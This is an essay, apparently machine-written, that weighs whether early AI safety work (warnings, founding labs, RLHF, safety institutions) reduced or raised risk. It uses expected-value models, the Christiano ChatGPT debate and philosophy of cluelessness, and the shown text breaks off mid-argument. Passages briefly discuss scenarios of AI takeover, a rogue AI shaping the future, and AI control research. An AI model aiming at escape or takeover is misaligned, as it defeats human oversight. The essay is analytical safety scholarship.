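# Why We Cannot Yet Say Whether Early AI Safety Efforts Helped or Harmed

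## The early efforts and what it means to score them

The early AI safety efforts were attempts by a small number of researchers, writers, donors and entrepreneurs, between about 2000 and the early 2020s, to make the arrival of very powerful artificial intelligence less dangerous. Some warned of the danger. Others founded companies that were meant to build the technology carefully, developed ways of training AI systems to do what people want, or set up organisations to work on the problem. They were worried about roughly what a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers described as "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports that more than half of the respondents gave this at least a 10% chance.

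The people behind these efforts now get credit for preparing the world for dangerous AI and blame for hastening it. In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews attended a conference on effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and wrote in Vox that speculation about AI was distracting its members from the world's poorest people. He took this back in April 2026 in *The AI people have been right a lot*. He now thinks the people he met at the conference who took AI seriously went on to do "incredibly impactful work". One was Chris Olah, who more or less founded mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, and helped found the AI company Anthropic. Matthews is not a neutral witness, since he now works for the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, which has paid for a good deal of AI safety work.

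Critics also point to Anthropic. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, the blogger henryaj replied to Matthews that people who feared AI ended up in key jobs at the companies speeding up its development. They worked out early how predictably language models improve with size, which made it less risky to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training one, and they developed the training method that turned those models into useful assistants. henryaj admits that all this might have happened anyway. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, makes the related complaint that the movement has grown too close to the companies.

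Matthews and henryaj disagree less than they seem to. Matthews holds that the people who worried about AI foresaw how important it would become, and that their work was "impactful", meaning that its effects were large. The blogger henryaj accepts both points but thinks the effects may well have been bad.

### Four kinds of effort

Warning is the oldest kind of early safety effort and takes the fewest resources. Matthews recalls that the main panel at the 2015 conference had the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and the AI safety researcher Nate Soares discussing an AI takeover. A warning has effects only through the people who hear it, who may respond very differently. One listener takes up safety research, another lobbies for regulation, and a third concludes that a technology this powerful is worth building first. Eliezer Yudkowsky was one of the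 earliest to raise the alarm. In a 2025 New York Times profile of him, reprinted by DT Next as *DoomsdAI*, the reporter mentions routinely meeting employees of top AI companies who chose their careers after reading his Harry Potter fan fiction.

The case for founding a laboratory on safety grounds is that somebody will build powerful AI, so it should be somebody careful. OpenAI, which began in December 2015, is the usual example. People dispute how much this concern caused the labs to be founded. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision" to start the company, a remark that both DT Next and Alton's *The end is nigh* repeat. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, an interview about Karen Hao's book on the company, instead emphasizes a "faith-based" quest for human-level AI, combined with ordinary capitalism. Alexander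 points out that the heads of the labs were giving the same warnings before they had companies. This is decent evidence that they meant the warnings, but weaker evidence that worry led them to found the labs, because a person can sincerely fear a technology and still go into business for money or glory.

Alignment methods are techniques for getting an AI system to do what its makers intend. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and colleagues demonstrated in 2017. People compare pairs of the system's outputs and choose the one they prefer. A second model learns from these choices to predict what people will like, and engineers train the original system to score well on those predictions. OpenAI later used RLHF to train ChatGPT. A model that follows instructions is easier to control and much easier to sell.

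Safety institutions are organisations whose main business is reducing the danger from AI, such as research non-profits, grant-makers and government testing bodies. They are awkward to score because their positions can change. According to TIME, Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2000. A score for the institute would have to cover several changes in his views. As a young man he wanted to build a human-level AI himself. Later he pursued "friendly AI", came to think it very difficult if not impossible, and by March 2023 was calling in TIME for a total halt to development.

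### Sign, baseline and the transition

Scoring an effort means comparing the actual history of the world with a baseline, the history that would have happened without the effort. Let V₁ be the value of the actual history, including the part still to come, and V₀ the value of the baseline. The effect of the effort is V₁ − V₀. Its sign is positive if the effort made the world better than it would otherwise have been, and negative if it made the world worse.

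An effort can therefore have a positive sign even if the outcome is bad. If AI does great damage but would have done more had nobody given warning, the warnings helped. Similarly, the founding of a laboratory could have a negative sign even if things go very well, because they would have gone better without it.

An act's effect is the difference between what happened and the baseline, which is what would have happened without the act. We speak of having observed an act's effects, but we can never observe the baseline. The philosopher Hilary Greaves makes this point in *Cluelessness* (2016), in a footnote about judging acts after the event.

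People also pick the wrong baseline. In the 2023 discussion under Christiano's post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one reader argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, then Christiano's work on it must have been neutral. The reply was that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters". On that view, the baseline is a world that gets RLHF later, from other people, and perhaps in a cruder form. How much later is an empirical question, and the guesses can be small. One participant in the same discussion estimated that powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. Acceleration means bringing powerful AI about sooner than in the baseline, and we can't call it good or bad until we say what the extra weeks would have been good for.

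If others would not have developed RLHF, then according to the answer, the work did cause harm by making AI more capable, but someone still has to weigh that harm against the benefits. So the same reader's conclusion that the work would then be harmful on balance does not follow either.

The baseline also depends on how many of the efforts we imagine removing. If we remove only RLHF, the warnings that helped draw researchers to the subject remain, but if we remove all four kinds of effort, it is hard to say who would have been working on what. So we cannot tell whether the efforts helped or harmed overall by scoring each one separately and adding up the scores, and disputes over who deserves credit start from this problem.

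The last term, "the transition", means the period in which AI comes to match and exceed people at most important work, together with its immediate aftermath. As of December 2026, the transition is not over. The early efforts tried to change how it goes, and if their founders were even roughly right about the stakes, most of the good or harm they did will come from their effect on how it ends.

### Three verdicts

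Arguments about these efforts often confuse three kinds of verdict. A decision-time verdict is about whether a decision was reasonable given the information available at the time. An interim verdict is about what the effects look like so far. A final verdict is about what the effort did in the end, so nobody can give one until the transition is over.

The answers can differ, as they do in medicine. Suppose that of every hundred patients with some heart condition, thirty die within a year if treated with drugs and five die if they have an operation. A surgeon operates on one of these patients. Three days later the patient is walking around the ward, but a month later a blood clot from the operation kills him. The surgeon still made a good decision. The favourable interim verdict on day three turned out to be a poor guide. The final verdict is that the operation probably did harm, since seventy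 in a hundred such patients survive the year on drugs, although nobody can check whether this one would have. Many people will still think less of the surgeon because the patient died, a habit psychologists call outcome bias.

The expected value of a bet is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. If someone offers to pay a gambler £100 when a fair coin lands heads, in return for £10 when it lands tails, the expected value to the gambler is ½ × £100 − ½ × £10 = £45. Accepting is sensible, even though the gambler will lose £10 half the time. If the gambler instead risks £10 to win £20 by rolling a six, the expected value is ⅙ × £20 − ⅚ × £10 = −£5. This is a bad bet, although the gambler will still win it one time in six.

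Matthews writes that the people he met in 2015 made a heavy personal bet on AI and that it succeeded. They were right that AI would matter enormously. Whether founding a lab or inventing a training method made the arrival of AI go better is a separate question, and nobody knows the answer yet.

### Objective and expected betterness

Greaves precisely distinguishes how an act turns out from how it looked beforehand. If a person can do either A₁ or A₂, then A₁ is objectively better, as far as consequences go, if and only if its consequences are better than those of A₂. All consequences count, for all time, including those nobody could have foreseen. A₁ is better in expectation (Greaves says "subjectively" better) if and only if its consequences have the higher expected value, using the probabilities the person assigned at the time of the decision.

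Greaves allows a variant that uses the probabilities the evidence supported, whatever the person believed. The difference is unimportant for most of her argument, but it could be large for the founders of a company. Someone who in 2015 was wildly overconfident that a careful lab would stay careful might pass if judged by his own beliefs but fail if judged by the evidence. A decision-time verdict should go by the evidence because it rests on the information available at the time. A careful interim verdict repeats the same kind of calculation with what is known today. Only the final verdict aims at objective betterness, and even that requires a guess about the baseline.

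Greaves's own argument raises an objection to giving objective betterness any weight. Helping an old lady across the road delays a few passers-by by some seconds. Before long this alters which children people conceive, and then everything that those children and their descendants do. Greaves argues that such effects neither fade nor cancel out. If 10,000 independent effects each add or subtract one unit of value with equal chance, the total is on average about 80 units from zero, and this distance grows with the square root of the number of effects. She concludes that nobody can be justified in being much more than 50% confident that one act is objectively better than another. If so, the objective sign of founding OpenAI is unknown, but this is equally true of everyday acts such as buying a sandwich.

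Untraceable long-run effects cancel in expectation. It is equally plausible that helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century and that leaving her on the kerb does, so neither possibility is a reason for or against helping her. The early safety efforts' effects on the transition are different, because people have reasons to expect them to be good or bad, and any survivors will be able to see how the transition ends. It therefore makes sense to ignore the untraceable effects and score the efforts on the rest.

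That leaves a narrower claim to test, that we don't know whether the early AI safety efforts are objectively good or bad on net, counting their effects on the transition and through it, because the transition is unresolved. A commenter on the forum post *A note about differential technological development* made a version of this claim. Differential technological development means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, and people have used the idea to defend research that makes AI both safer and more capable. The commenter objected that most of the ways in which such work could help with alignment "haven't happened yet". People can therefore argue for any verdict on the net effect, and researchers will naturally prefer one that makes their own work good.

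Even if the claim is true, an effort may still have an expected sign. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an effort has a 60% chance of making the world 10 units better and a 40% chance of making it 8 units worse. Its expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8, so its expected sign is positive even though its objective sign is unknown, and a donor could reasonably fund more of the same. It is less clear whether anybody has grounds for numbers like these, because there are substantial reasons on both sides and perhaps no clear way to weigh them. Greaves calls this predicament complex cluelessness.

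The claim could also be false. Some efforts may do good, or harm, no matter how the transition ends, in which case we don't need to wait to judge them. Or the existing evidence may be strong enough to show how the transition will end.

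## How the sign depends on the danger of AI and the power of safeguards

Suppose an early safety effort brings powerful AI forward by t years. People would have used those years to prepare, so each one lost adds h percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe such as human extinction. The effort also produces something that makes AI safer, perhaps a training method or a testing body, and this removes s percentage points. Then

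change in the chance of catastrophe = h × t − s

and the effort lowers the risk only if s is greater than h × t. Someone who thinks that ten more years of preparation would cut the risk from 20% to 10% puts h at 1 point a year. On that view, an effort that brings AI forward by six months has to remove more than half a point to lower the risk.

The value of h could be negative. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, accepts that delay gives people more time to work on alignment. But a superintelligent AI could reduce most other threats to humanity's survival, so waiting for it leaves us exposed to those threats for longer. Delay can also create a hardware overhang, in which computing power keeps getting cheaper while AI development is paused, so progress jumps suddenly when development resumes.

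Powerful AI would bring benefits too, and acceleration brings those forward. Let b be the value of having them a year earlier, in units such that one unit makes up for one percentage point of added risk. The net value of the effort is then

s − h × t + b × t

which is the same as s − (h − b) × t. If b is larger than h, hurrying is good in itself, and the effort has a positive sign even if its safeguards are useless.

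Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes a case for a large b. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, which is 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. A superintelligence might cure the diseases and the ageing that kill most of them. If we count only people who are alive now, and treat a death from old age as just as bad as a death in an AI catastrophe, b is about 0.75 points a year. It is closer to 2.5 if we assume, as Bostrom does in his formal model, that people have 40 years left on average and the same chance of dying each year. Both figures are somewhat too high, because the benefits arrive only if the AI doesn't cause a catastrophe first.

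Bostrom also calculates how much risk would be worth taking if the only choice were to launch superintelligence now or never. Suppose it would raise people's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, and let x be the chance that it kills everyone. Launching lengthens their lives on average if (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which holds for any x below about 97%. When he adds the option of waiting while safety research progresses, the best delay is usually less than ten years.

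The answer can change for anyone who also cares about future generations. Extinction would prevent all of them from existing, whereas a year's delay would harm them very little, so b becomes tiny next to h. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about an effort and still give it opposite signs if only one of them counts future generations. Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations out, and in a forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström writes that the paper came as a bit of a shock to people who knew Bostrom as a leading advocate of reducing existential risk.

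### The four corners

Acceleration could be harmless or catastrophic, and safeguards could be decisive or irrelevant, which gives four extreme cases. The efforts have clearly done good if acceleration is harmless and the safeguards are decisive, and clearly done harm if acceleration is catastrophic and the safeguards don't work. If acceleration is harmless and the safeguards are irrelevant, the efforts made no difference to the risk, though they did slight good if people are better off getting AI early. If acceleration is catastrophic and the safeguards are decisive, we can't tell the sign without numbers, because s and h × t are both large and either could be larger.

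The two questions are connected, so we can't give each corner a probability by treating them as separate. If AI was never dangerous, acceleration did no harm and the safeguards had nothing to prevent, so both h and s are zero. Safeguards can save the world while acceleration does no harm only if AI is dangerous in a way that extra years wouldn't help with. That could happen if the crucial safeguard takes little time to apply once somebody has thought of it.

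The combination of catastrophic hurrying and useless safeguards is also odd, because losing time raises the risk only if somebody would have used that time to make AI safer. If nobody could ever find a way to make AI safer, the effort's safeguards would be worthless, but so would an extra year of research, and hurrying would bring the catastrophe forward without making it more likely.

Let P be the chance of catastrophe, and suppose that each year of preparation removes a fraction r of that danger and the effort's safeguards remove a fraction k. Then h = r × P and s = k × P, so the condition s > h × t becomes k > r × t, which does not depend on P. For example, suppose the danger is 20%, a year of preparation removes a twentieth of it, and the effort's safeguards remove a hundredth of it but the effort shortens preparation by a tenth of a year. Then s is 0.2 percentage points and h × t is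 0.1 points, so the effort lowers the risk. If the danger is only 2%, s is 0.02 points and h × t is 0.01 points, so the effort still lowers the risk, but by a tenth as much.

On these assumptions, if we discovered that AI is more dangerous than we thought, we would learn that the efforts mattered more, but not whether they raised or lowered the risk. The danger does affect the sign of their overall effect, because the benefits of earlier AI don't shrink when the danger does. If the danger is small enough, those benefits outweigh everything else, and any effort that sped AI up is slightly positive. But time and safeguards may not each remove a fixed share of the danger, since some dangers might be easy to fix while others need decades of work.

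### The argument over RLHF and ChatGPT

In January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Paul Christiano defended his work on RLHF in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. RLHF trains models on human ratings, while its main alternative, supervised fine-tuning, trains them to imitate good answers that people write or select. Much of the debate in the post's comments is about how much better RLHF is than supervised fine-tuning.

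Christiano thinks researchers can't make much progress on the harder alignment problems until they have built the simple solution and seen how it fails. Before 2017, most of the machine learning researchers he talked to thought that training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had little interest in what would go wrong if it worked. More ambitious methods use the same components as RLHF. One is debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge answers that the person couldn't judge alone.

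Christiano admits that the benefits came late. Most of the follow-up work didn't succeed with GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, and he had expected some of it to work on models about a hundred times smaller than those it turned out to need. The objection he finds most compelling is that he could have left RLHF to others and worked in the meantime on methods better suited to small models. This objection amounts to arguing that s was small.

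He thinks t was small as well, since other people were bound to develop RLHF eventually. His "wild guess" is that his work on RLHF and early language models sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two guesses are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. He also thinks losing those days did little harm, because so few people were working on AI risk in 2018.

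RLHF was useful to people with no interest in safety. OpenAI's InstructGPT, which was trained with RLHF, had 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) but performed as well as a model with 175 billion, according to *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*.

A critic in the comments, whom Christiano calls Oliver, thought t was much larger. The critic saw RLHF as the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and estimated that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI by setting off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value. To explain this figure, the critic later said that total AI investment in 2023 might be $200 billion to $500 billion, and that perhaps $50 billion to $125 billion of it depended on which products took off. ChatGPT was by far the most successful product, so it seemed fair to credit it with 8% to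 20% of that smaller amount.

Christiano at first called the $10 billion figure unreasonable, but he was happy to accept it once he saw how broadly the critic was counting. He guessed that this amount, 2% to 5% of all AI investment, would bring powerful AI forward by a week or two, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only one year. He also made the estimate of one to four weeks for the ChatGPT release. The critic expected the new money to go to projects that aimed more directly at human-level AI, and estimated 8 to 16 weeks.

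These estimates are for the release of ChatGPT, and the effect of RLHF alone could be much smaller. The critic credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, but Christiano thought a chatbot trained only to imitate good conversations would have had very similar effects, since ChatGPT was easy to use and most people hadn't noticed how good language models had become.

A rough test came in February 2023, when Microsoft released a Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, that had apparently not gone through RLHF. The critic judged it "economically unviable" and concluded that RLHF had mattered a lot. But the account of Sydney's training was an outsider's guess. Another participant pointed out that earlier models without RLHF didn't share some of Sydney's faults, such as repeating itself, so Microsoft may have just trained it badly.

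### Four weeks in the model

Suppose everyone agrees on an acceleration of four weeks (0.077 years), the top of Christiano's range, and that the release of ChatGPT removed 0.1 percentage points of risk, for instance by alerting governments to the danger. If h is 0.1 points a year, the acceleration adds about 0.008 points, so the total risk falls and the sign is positive. If h is 5 points a year, it adds about 0.38 points, so the total risk rises and the sign is negative.

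The table gives the added risk, in percentage points, for different lengths of acceleration. The release lowers the risk wherever the figure is below 0.1.

| Risk added per lost year (h) | 1 week | 4 weeks | 16 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| 1 point | 0.019 | 0.077 | 0.308 |
| 5 points | 0.096 | 0.385 | 1.538 |

With h at 0.1, the sign is positive even on the critic's highest estimate of the acceleration. With h at 5, it is negative on every estimate except the lowest in Christiano's range, where the effect is almost exactly neutral. For a four-week acceleration, the break-even value of h is 1.3 points a year. Neither 0.1 nor 5 is absurd. Someone who thinks ten more years would reduce the risk by a single point would choose 0.1, and someone who thinks the danger is 50% and that ten years of hard work would remove it would choose 5. Christiano and the critic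 could therefore have agreed exactly on the acceleration and still disagreed about the sign.

The benefits of earlier AI change the sign only in close cases. At 0.75 points a year, four weeks of benefits are worth 0.06 points. That is too little to make the release net positive if h is 5, and if h is 0.1 the release is already net positive without them.

Another of Christiano's arguments could matter more. He says that if people had held back RLHF, they would have underestimated AI for longer and then rushed to catch up, so progress would have been slower at first but faster and more abrupt later. He thinks this cancels most of the benefit of delay. If it cancels 80%, an h of 5 effectively becomes 1, four weeks add only 0.077 points, and the sign is positive again.

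*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), a reply from the AI safety company Conjecture, rejects this argument, arguing that there is no clear line between using up an overhang and discovering new abilities. For a few years, only a few people knew about chain-of-thought prompting, a way of getting better answers from a model by having it reason step by step. Once it became public, the labs began training models to do it. Conjecture takes this as proof that ignorance can slow AI down considerably. Ignorance did delay the labs by a few years, but they then caught up, as Christiano would expect.

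Conjecture also argues that small accelerations matter more when they come early, because AI progress is roughly exponential at first. But an early discovery brings a given capability forward by more than a later one only if it also makes subsequent progress faster, as ChatGPT may have done by attracting money. If progress becomes 1% faster for good, a goal ten years away arrives five weeks sooner, and a goal two years away arrives one week sooner. A discovery that raises capability just once saves the same amount of time whenever it comes. If capability doubles every year and a discovery raises it by 5%, the absolute gap between the worlds with and without the discovery keeps growing, but the lead stays at the time it takes to grow 5%, which is under four weeks.

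Conjecture also argues that if every alignment researcher excuses a small acceleration, the total quickly becomes large. A hundred people who each bring AI forward by three days together bring it forward by ten months. But their safety work adds up as well. If s is greater than h × t for each of them, it is also greater for all hundred together, unless they duplicate one another's safety work. The warning is a good one for people who leave t out of the calculation because it is small.

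### Races, newcomers and late years

An effort can raise the risk without changing the date. Besides the lost weeks, the critic worried that ChatGPT would bring more companies into the race. To the critic, Microsoft and Google seemed less careful than the labs then in the lead, and regulating AI would be harder with both of them committed to it. Another participant replied that large companies often welcome rules that hurt smaller competitors more, and that a run of startling AI products might increase public support for regulation. Nobody in the thread estimated the size of these effects, although even a small one could be decisive. In the four-week example with h at 0.1, a race that adds a tenth of a point of risk is enough to make the sign negative.

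Christiano suggested the extra people entering the field probably mattered more than the lost weeks. Some newcomers make AI more capable and others make it safer, so together they add to both t and s.

The model also gives every lost year the same weight, which is probably wrong. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once developers have a system that is ready to become human-level AI, because researchers can then study that system and use it in their work. He imagines weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fairly rapid progress, then diminishing returns. If each month of very rapid progress removes one point of risk, h is 12 points a year in that period, and losing four weeks of it leaves the risk 0.9 points higher. Losing four weeks in 2018, with h at 0.1, leaves it 0.008 points higher.

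The effect of an early acceleration therefore depends on which part of the schedule it shortens. If ChatGPT moved the whole schedule forward by a month and developers still take as long as they otherwise would over the last steps, the world lost a month of the early period, when safety research was slow. In many of Bostrom's scenarios it is best to hurry through that period, and in some of those it is also best to pause at the end. But a developer will pause only if its position allows it to wait. If the race leaves more companies close behind the leader, the leader has less time to pause, and the lost month may be one of the more valuable months near the end.

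Better safeguards can make people hurry. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* weighs the danger of launching a superintelligent AI against the risk of extinction from other causes and the speed of safety progress. It finds that a risk of a few percent could easily be rational for humanity to take, but that selfish developers who value their own survival should be willing to take even bigger risks. If a developer would launch at a 15% risk but not at 30%, a new safety technique that cuts the danger from 30% to 15% leads them to launch today. Without it, they might have waited years, until other research had brought the danger down to 5%.

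### Efforts that cause little acceleration

Some safety work hardly speeds AI up. A body that tests finished models for dangerous abilities, for example, gives companies much less to sell than RLHF did. If t is zero, h drops out of the calculation, and the effort lowers the risk as long as its safety work does any good. People who do this kind of work can fairly say that the sign of their effect is less uncertain than that of a lab or a training method.

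A small t is not enough to support the reply, because s may be small too. An effort lowers the risk overall only if s divided by t, the risk removed for each year of acceleration, is greater than h. If an effort removes 0.1 points and accelerates AI by four weeks, h must be below 1.3 points a year. The same limit applies to an effort that removes 0.0036 points and accelerates AI by one day.

The safety work also has to do some good. A test that wrongly clears a dangerous model makes matters worse. Critics similarly complain that RLHF hides bad behaviour and gives people a false sense of security. Christiano answers that researchers can still train models without RLHF to study the problems, and that companies would otherwise have covered up most of them with cruder fixes.

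Warnings about AI are harder to classify. If Altman was right that Yudkowsky was critical in the decision to start OpenAI, the warnings may have brought powerful AI forward by more than RLHF did, even though they give companies nothing to sell.

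## Unknown sign or no definite sign

People who say that we can't tell whether the early warnings about AI did good could mean three different things. The most modest is that we don't know whether the warnings' net effect was good or bad, though they may still have been a good bet.

A stronger claim is that the expected sign is fragile. The evidence supports some probability that the warnings helped, and therefore an expected value, but this value is so close to zero that a modest correction would change it from positive to negative.

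The strongest claim is that there is no fact about whether the evidence suggests the warnings helped or harmed. On this view, the warnings have a positive expected value under some reasonable probabilities and a negative one under others, and the evidence gives no reason to prefer any of these probabilities. Their expected value then has no definite sign, although their actual effect may still have one.

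The difference matters to a donor. If the expected sign is positive but fragile, the donor has a weak reason to fund more warnings and a good reason to look for better evidence first. If there is no definite expected sign, the likely consequences give the donor no reason for or against funding them.

### Greaves's three conditions

In *Cluelessness*, Greaves separates complex cluelessness from a harmless kind that she calls simple, as when the untraceable effects of helping the old lady across the road cancel in expectation. A choice between two acts, A₁ and A₂, is a complex case if it meets three conditions:

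- There are some reasons to expect the unforeseeable consequences of A₁ to be, as a general tendency, much better than those of A₂.
- There are also some reasons to expect the opposite.
- It is unclear how to weigh the two sets of reasons against each other.

Her main example is a charity that hands out bednets against malaria. The nets save children's lives cheaply, but they also change the size of the population. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad, and they don't cancel out because they aren't symmetrical.

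An effect can be "unforeseeable" in Greaves's sense even if people have talked about it for years. She counts an effect as foreseeable only if we can predict it with reasonable confidence or have clear overall reason to think it more likely after one act than the other.

Let A₁ be the public warnings about AI from about 2000 onwards, and A₂ silence. There is some reason to expect the warnings to do good, since people who fear a technology are more likely to work on making it safe and to press governments to oversee it. There is also reason to expect harm, because anyone who warns that AI could take over the world is telling engineers and investors how powerful it could be. Altman's remark that Yudkowsky was critical in the decision to start OpenAI is some evidence that this happened.

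Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, offers a way to check whether such reasons are more than stories about chance. He distinguishes sensitive causes, which produce their effect only if many other circumstances are just right, from insensitive causes, which produce it in a wide range of circumstances. Smoking is an insensitive cause of lung cancer, whereas helping the old lady may cause the birth of a particular child, but only very sensitively. Friederich argues that cluelessness is typically complex when we have reason to think that an act may insensitively cause important unforeseeable effects.

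If OpenAI was founded only because one essay happened to reach one entrepreneur in the right week, its founding was a sensitive effect, and nobody writing in 2005 needed to allow for it. But the general tendency looks insensitive. If enough ambitious people hear that a technology will be immensely powerful, some of them will try to build it, whoever they are. Warnings just as dependably lead some people to become safety researchers, so there are real reasons to expect both harm and benefit.

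The claim that it is unclear how to weigh them is easier to dispute. We can combine the numbers by comparing s with h × t, but that doesn't give us their values, and in the dispute over RLHF and ChatGPT a defensible change in h was enough to reverse the sign. For the warnings, even t is hard to estimate, because they worked entirely through other people's decisions.

Greaves rejects defaulting to 50% when the arguments about a complex case are inconclusive. One of her examples shows that the number depends on how we divide the possibilities. Suppose we know only that someone is about to take a book from a shelf. The chance that it is red seems to be a half if we divide the possibilities into "red" and "not red", but a tenth if we divide them into ten colours. Similarly, the chance that the warnings helped seems to be a half if the possibilities are "helped" and "harmed", but two thirds if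 they are "helped through research", "helped through regulation" and "harmed by inspiring new labs".

Greaves is not sure how deep the problem goes. Choosing a job or deciding whether to have children can meet all three conditions, and most people make these choices without feeling paralysed. She thinks the discomfort altruists feel about complex cases may therefore be misplaced or have another source. Her conditions are good evidence that the expected sign of the warnings is hard to estimate, but much weaker evidence that the warnings have no definite expected sign.

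### The unawareness argument

Anthony DiGiovanni makes the stronger case in a June 2026 forum post also titled *Cluelessness*. He calls it the unawareness argument and applies it to every choice, not only to early AI safety. It has three premises.

DiGiovanni's normative premise is that we can prefer one act to another on impartial grounds only if we have some reason to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all the possible consequences, would find that it has the higher expected value. A plausible rule of thumb is not enough on this view. Impartial grounds here are those that give weight to everyone's welfare, however distant they are in space or time.

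The conceptual premise is that if our picture of the consequences is too coarse, we have no reason to expect the idealised self to rank one act above the other, or to call them equal. Any precise expected value we wrote down would then be arbitrary, and so would an informal best guess.

The empirical premise is that our picture of the consequences is this coarse for any two acts. There are consequences nobody has thought of, and the ones people have thought of, such as "a misaligned AI takes over", lump together futures of very different value. DiGiovanni concludes that nobody has an impartial reason to prefer any act to any other. People may still have reasons to be honest or compassionate that don't depend on adding up all the consequences.

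DiGiovanni argues that we need grounds for believing that a rule of thumb tracks the consequences. The argument is a reply to objections that the normative premise is too demanding. For example, a chess player can have a good reason for a move, such as protecting the king, without knowing what a perfect player would think of it. But chess players have grounds for trusting the usual rules, because people have tried them in millions of games. We have no such grounds for AI, because nobody has seen even one transition to powerful AI, let alone compared transitions with and without early warnings.

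DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, works through an example about AI control, the study of how to stop an AI system from doing damage even if it is hostile. In one set of what he calls wild guesses, work on control makes it 2 percentage points less likely that a rogue AI shapes the long-run future. It makes it 1 point more likely that benevolent people do, 0.1 points more likely that malevolent people do, and 0.9 points more likely that something else happens. These futures are worth 0.7, 2, −0.2 and 0 respectively, so the expected effect is

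−0.02 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 2 + 0.001 × (−0.2) + 0.009 × 0 = +0.0058

If the future under benevolent people is worth only 0.2, the result is −0.0122. DiGiovanni thinks both values are plausible, because we don't know how carefully even well-meaning people would reflect before fixing their values permanently. Many readers will refuse to rate the future under benevolent people below the future under a rogue AI, but the result can be negative even if they rate it higher. On these guesses, the result is negative whenever the future under benevolent people is worth less than 1.42, about twice the value of the rogue AI's future, because control takes 2 points away from the rogue AI and gives only 1 of them to benevolent people.

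### One probability or a range

DiGiovanni represents our beliefs by a set of probabilities instead of a single one. He calls one act better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every probability in the set.

Suppose the warnings are worth +1 if they helped and −1 if they harmed, and silence is worth 0. If p is the probability that they helped, their expected value is p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1), which is 2p − 1.

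| Probability that the warnings helped | Expected value | Compared with silence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | +0.1 | better |
| 0.45 | −0.1 | worse |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | −0.4 to +0.4 | no ranking |
| 0.55 to 0.7 | +0.1 to +0.4 | better |

The expected value of warning is positive for someone who holds a single probability of 0.55, but has no definite sign for someone whose probability ranges from 0.3 to 0.7. The positive sign is fragile, since a drop to 0.45 reverses it. Having no definite sign is different from thinking that warning and silence are equally good. If p is exactly 0.5, adding a small bonus of 0.05 to warning makes it better than silence. With the range, the same bonus gives expected values from −0.35 to +0.45, which still don't rank the two options.

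The last row of the table shows that a range can also give a clear answer. This depends on whether the range extends below 0.5, so we need to know how to set its ends. When a participant in *AMA*, a forum discussion in July 2026, asked which probabilities belong in the set, DiGiovanni said that nobody has a complete standard for choosing probabilities, whether single or in sets. He advises trying to pick one in the ordinary way and, if the choice among several seems arbitrary, including them all. He admits that the ends of the range are themselves somewhat arbitrary. This matters little if the range extends well past 0.5 on both sides. But if one careful person's range starts at 0.48 and another's at 0.52, the claim that the warnings have no definite expected sign depends on a somewhat arbitrary choice of where the range starts.

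DiGiovanni argues that we can't assume the consequences nobody has thought of cancel out. He accepts such an assumption where there is real symmetry. If an urn holds a coin biased towards grey for every coin equally biased towards black, the chance that a coin drawn from it lands grey is exactly a half. But he doesn't think people come across possibilities so evenly. They notice the ones that interest them or that their friends discuss. This could make their picture too rosy or too gloomy, and not knowing which doesn't show that the bias is zero.

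### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational person never assigns a range of probabilities to a claim, because he thinks nobody can explain how a person with a range should act. He admits that ranges have some appeal. If a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag, it seems silly to insist on an exact probability that toothpaste comes next.

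He imagines someone who is offered two bets on whether it will rain tomorrow. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. The person knows both offers are coming, one straight after the other, and learns nothing about the weather in between. Taking both bets guarantees a profit of $5, so it can't be rational to refuse both.

If p is the probability of rain, bet A has an expected value of 15 − 25p dollars and bet B of 25p − 10. Someone with a single probability for rain refuses A only if p is at least 0.6 and B only if p is at most 0.4, so they never refuse both. Elga's example uses a range from 0.1 to 0.8, but a range from 0.3 to 0.7 leads to the same problem. Each bet's expected value then ranges from −$2.50 to $7.50. If it is permissible to refuse a bet whose expected value isn't positive at every probability in the range,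 the person may refuse A, then refuse B, and forgo a guaranteed $5.

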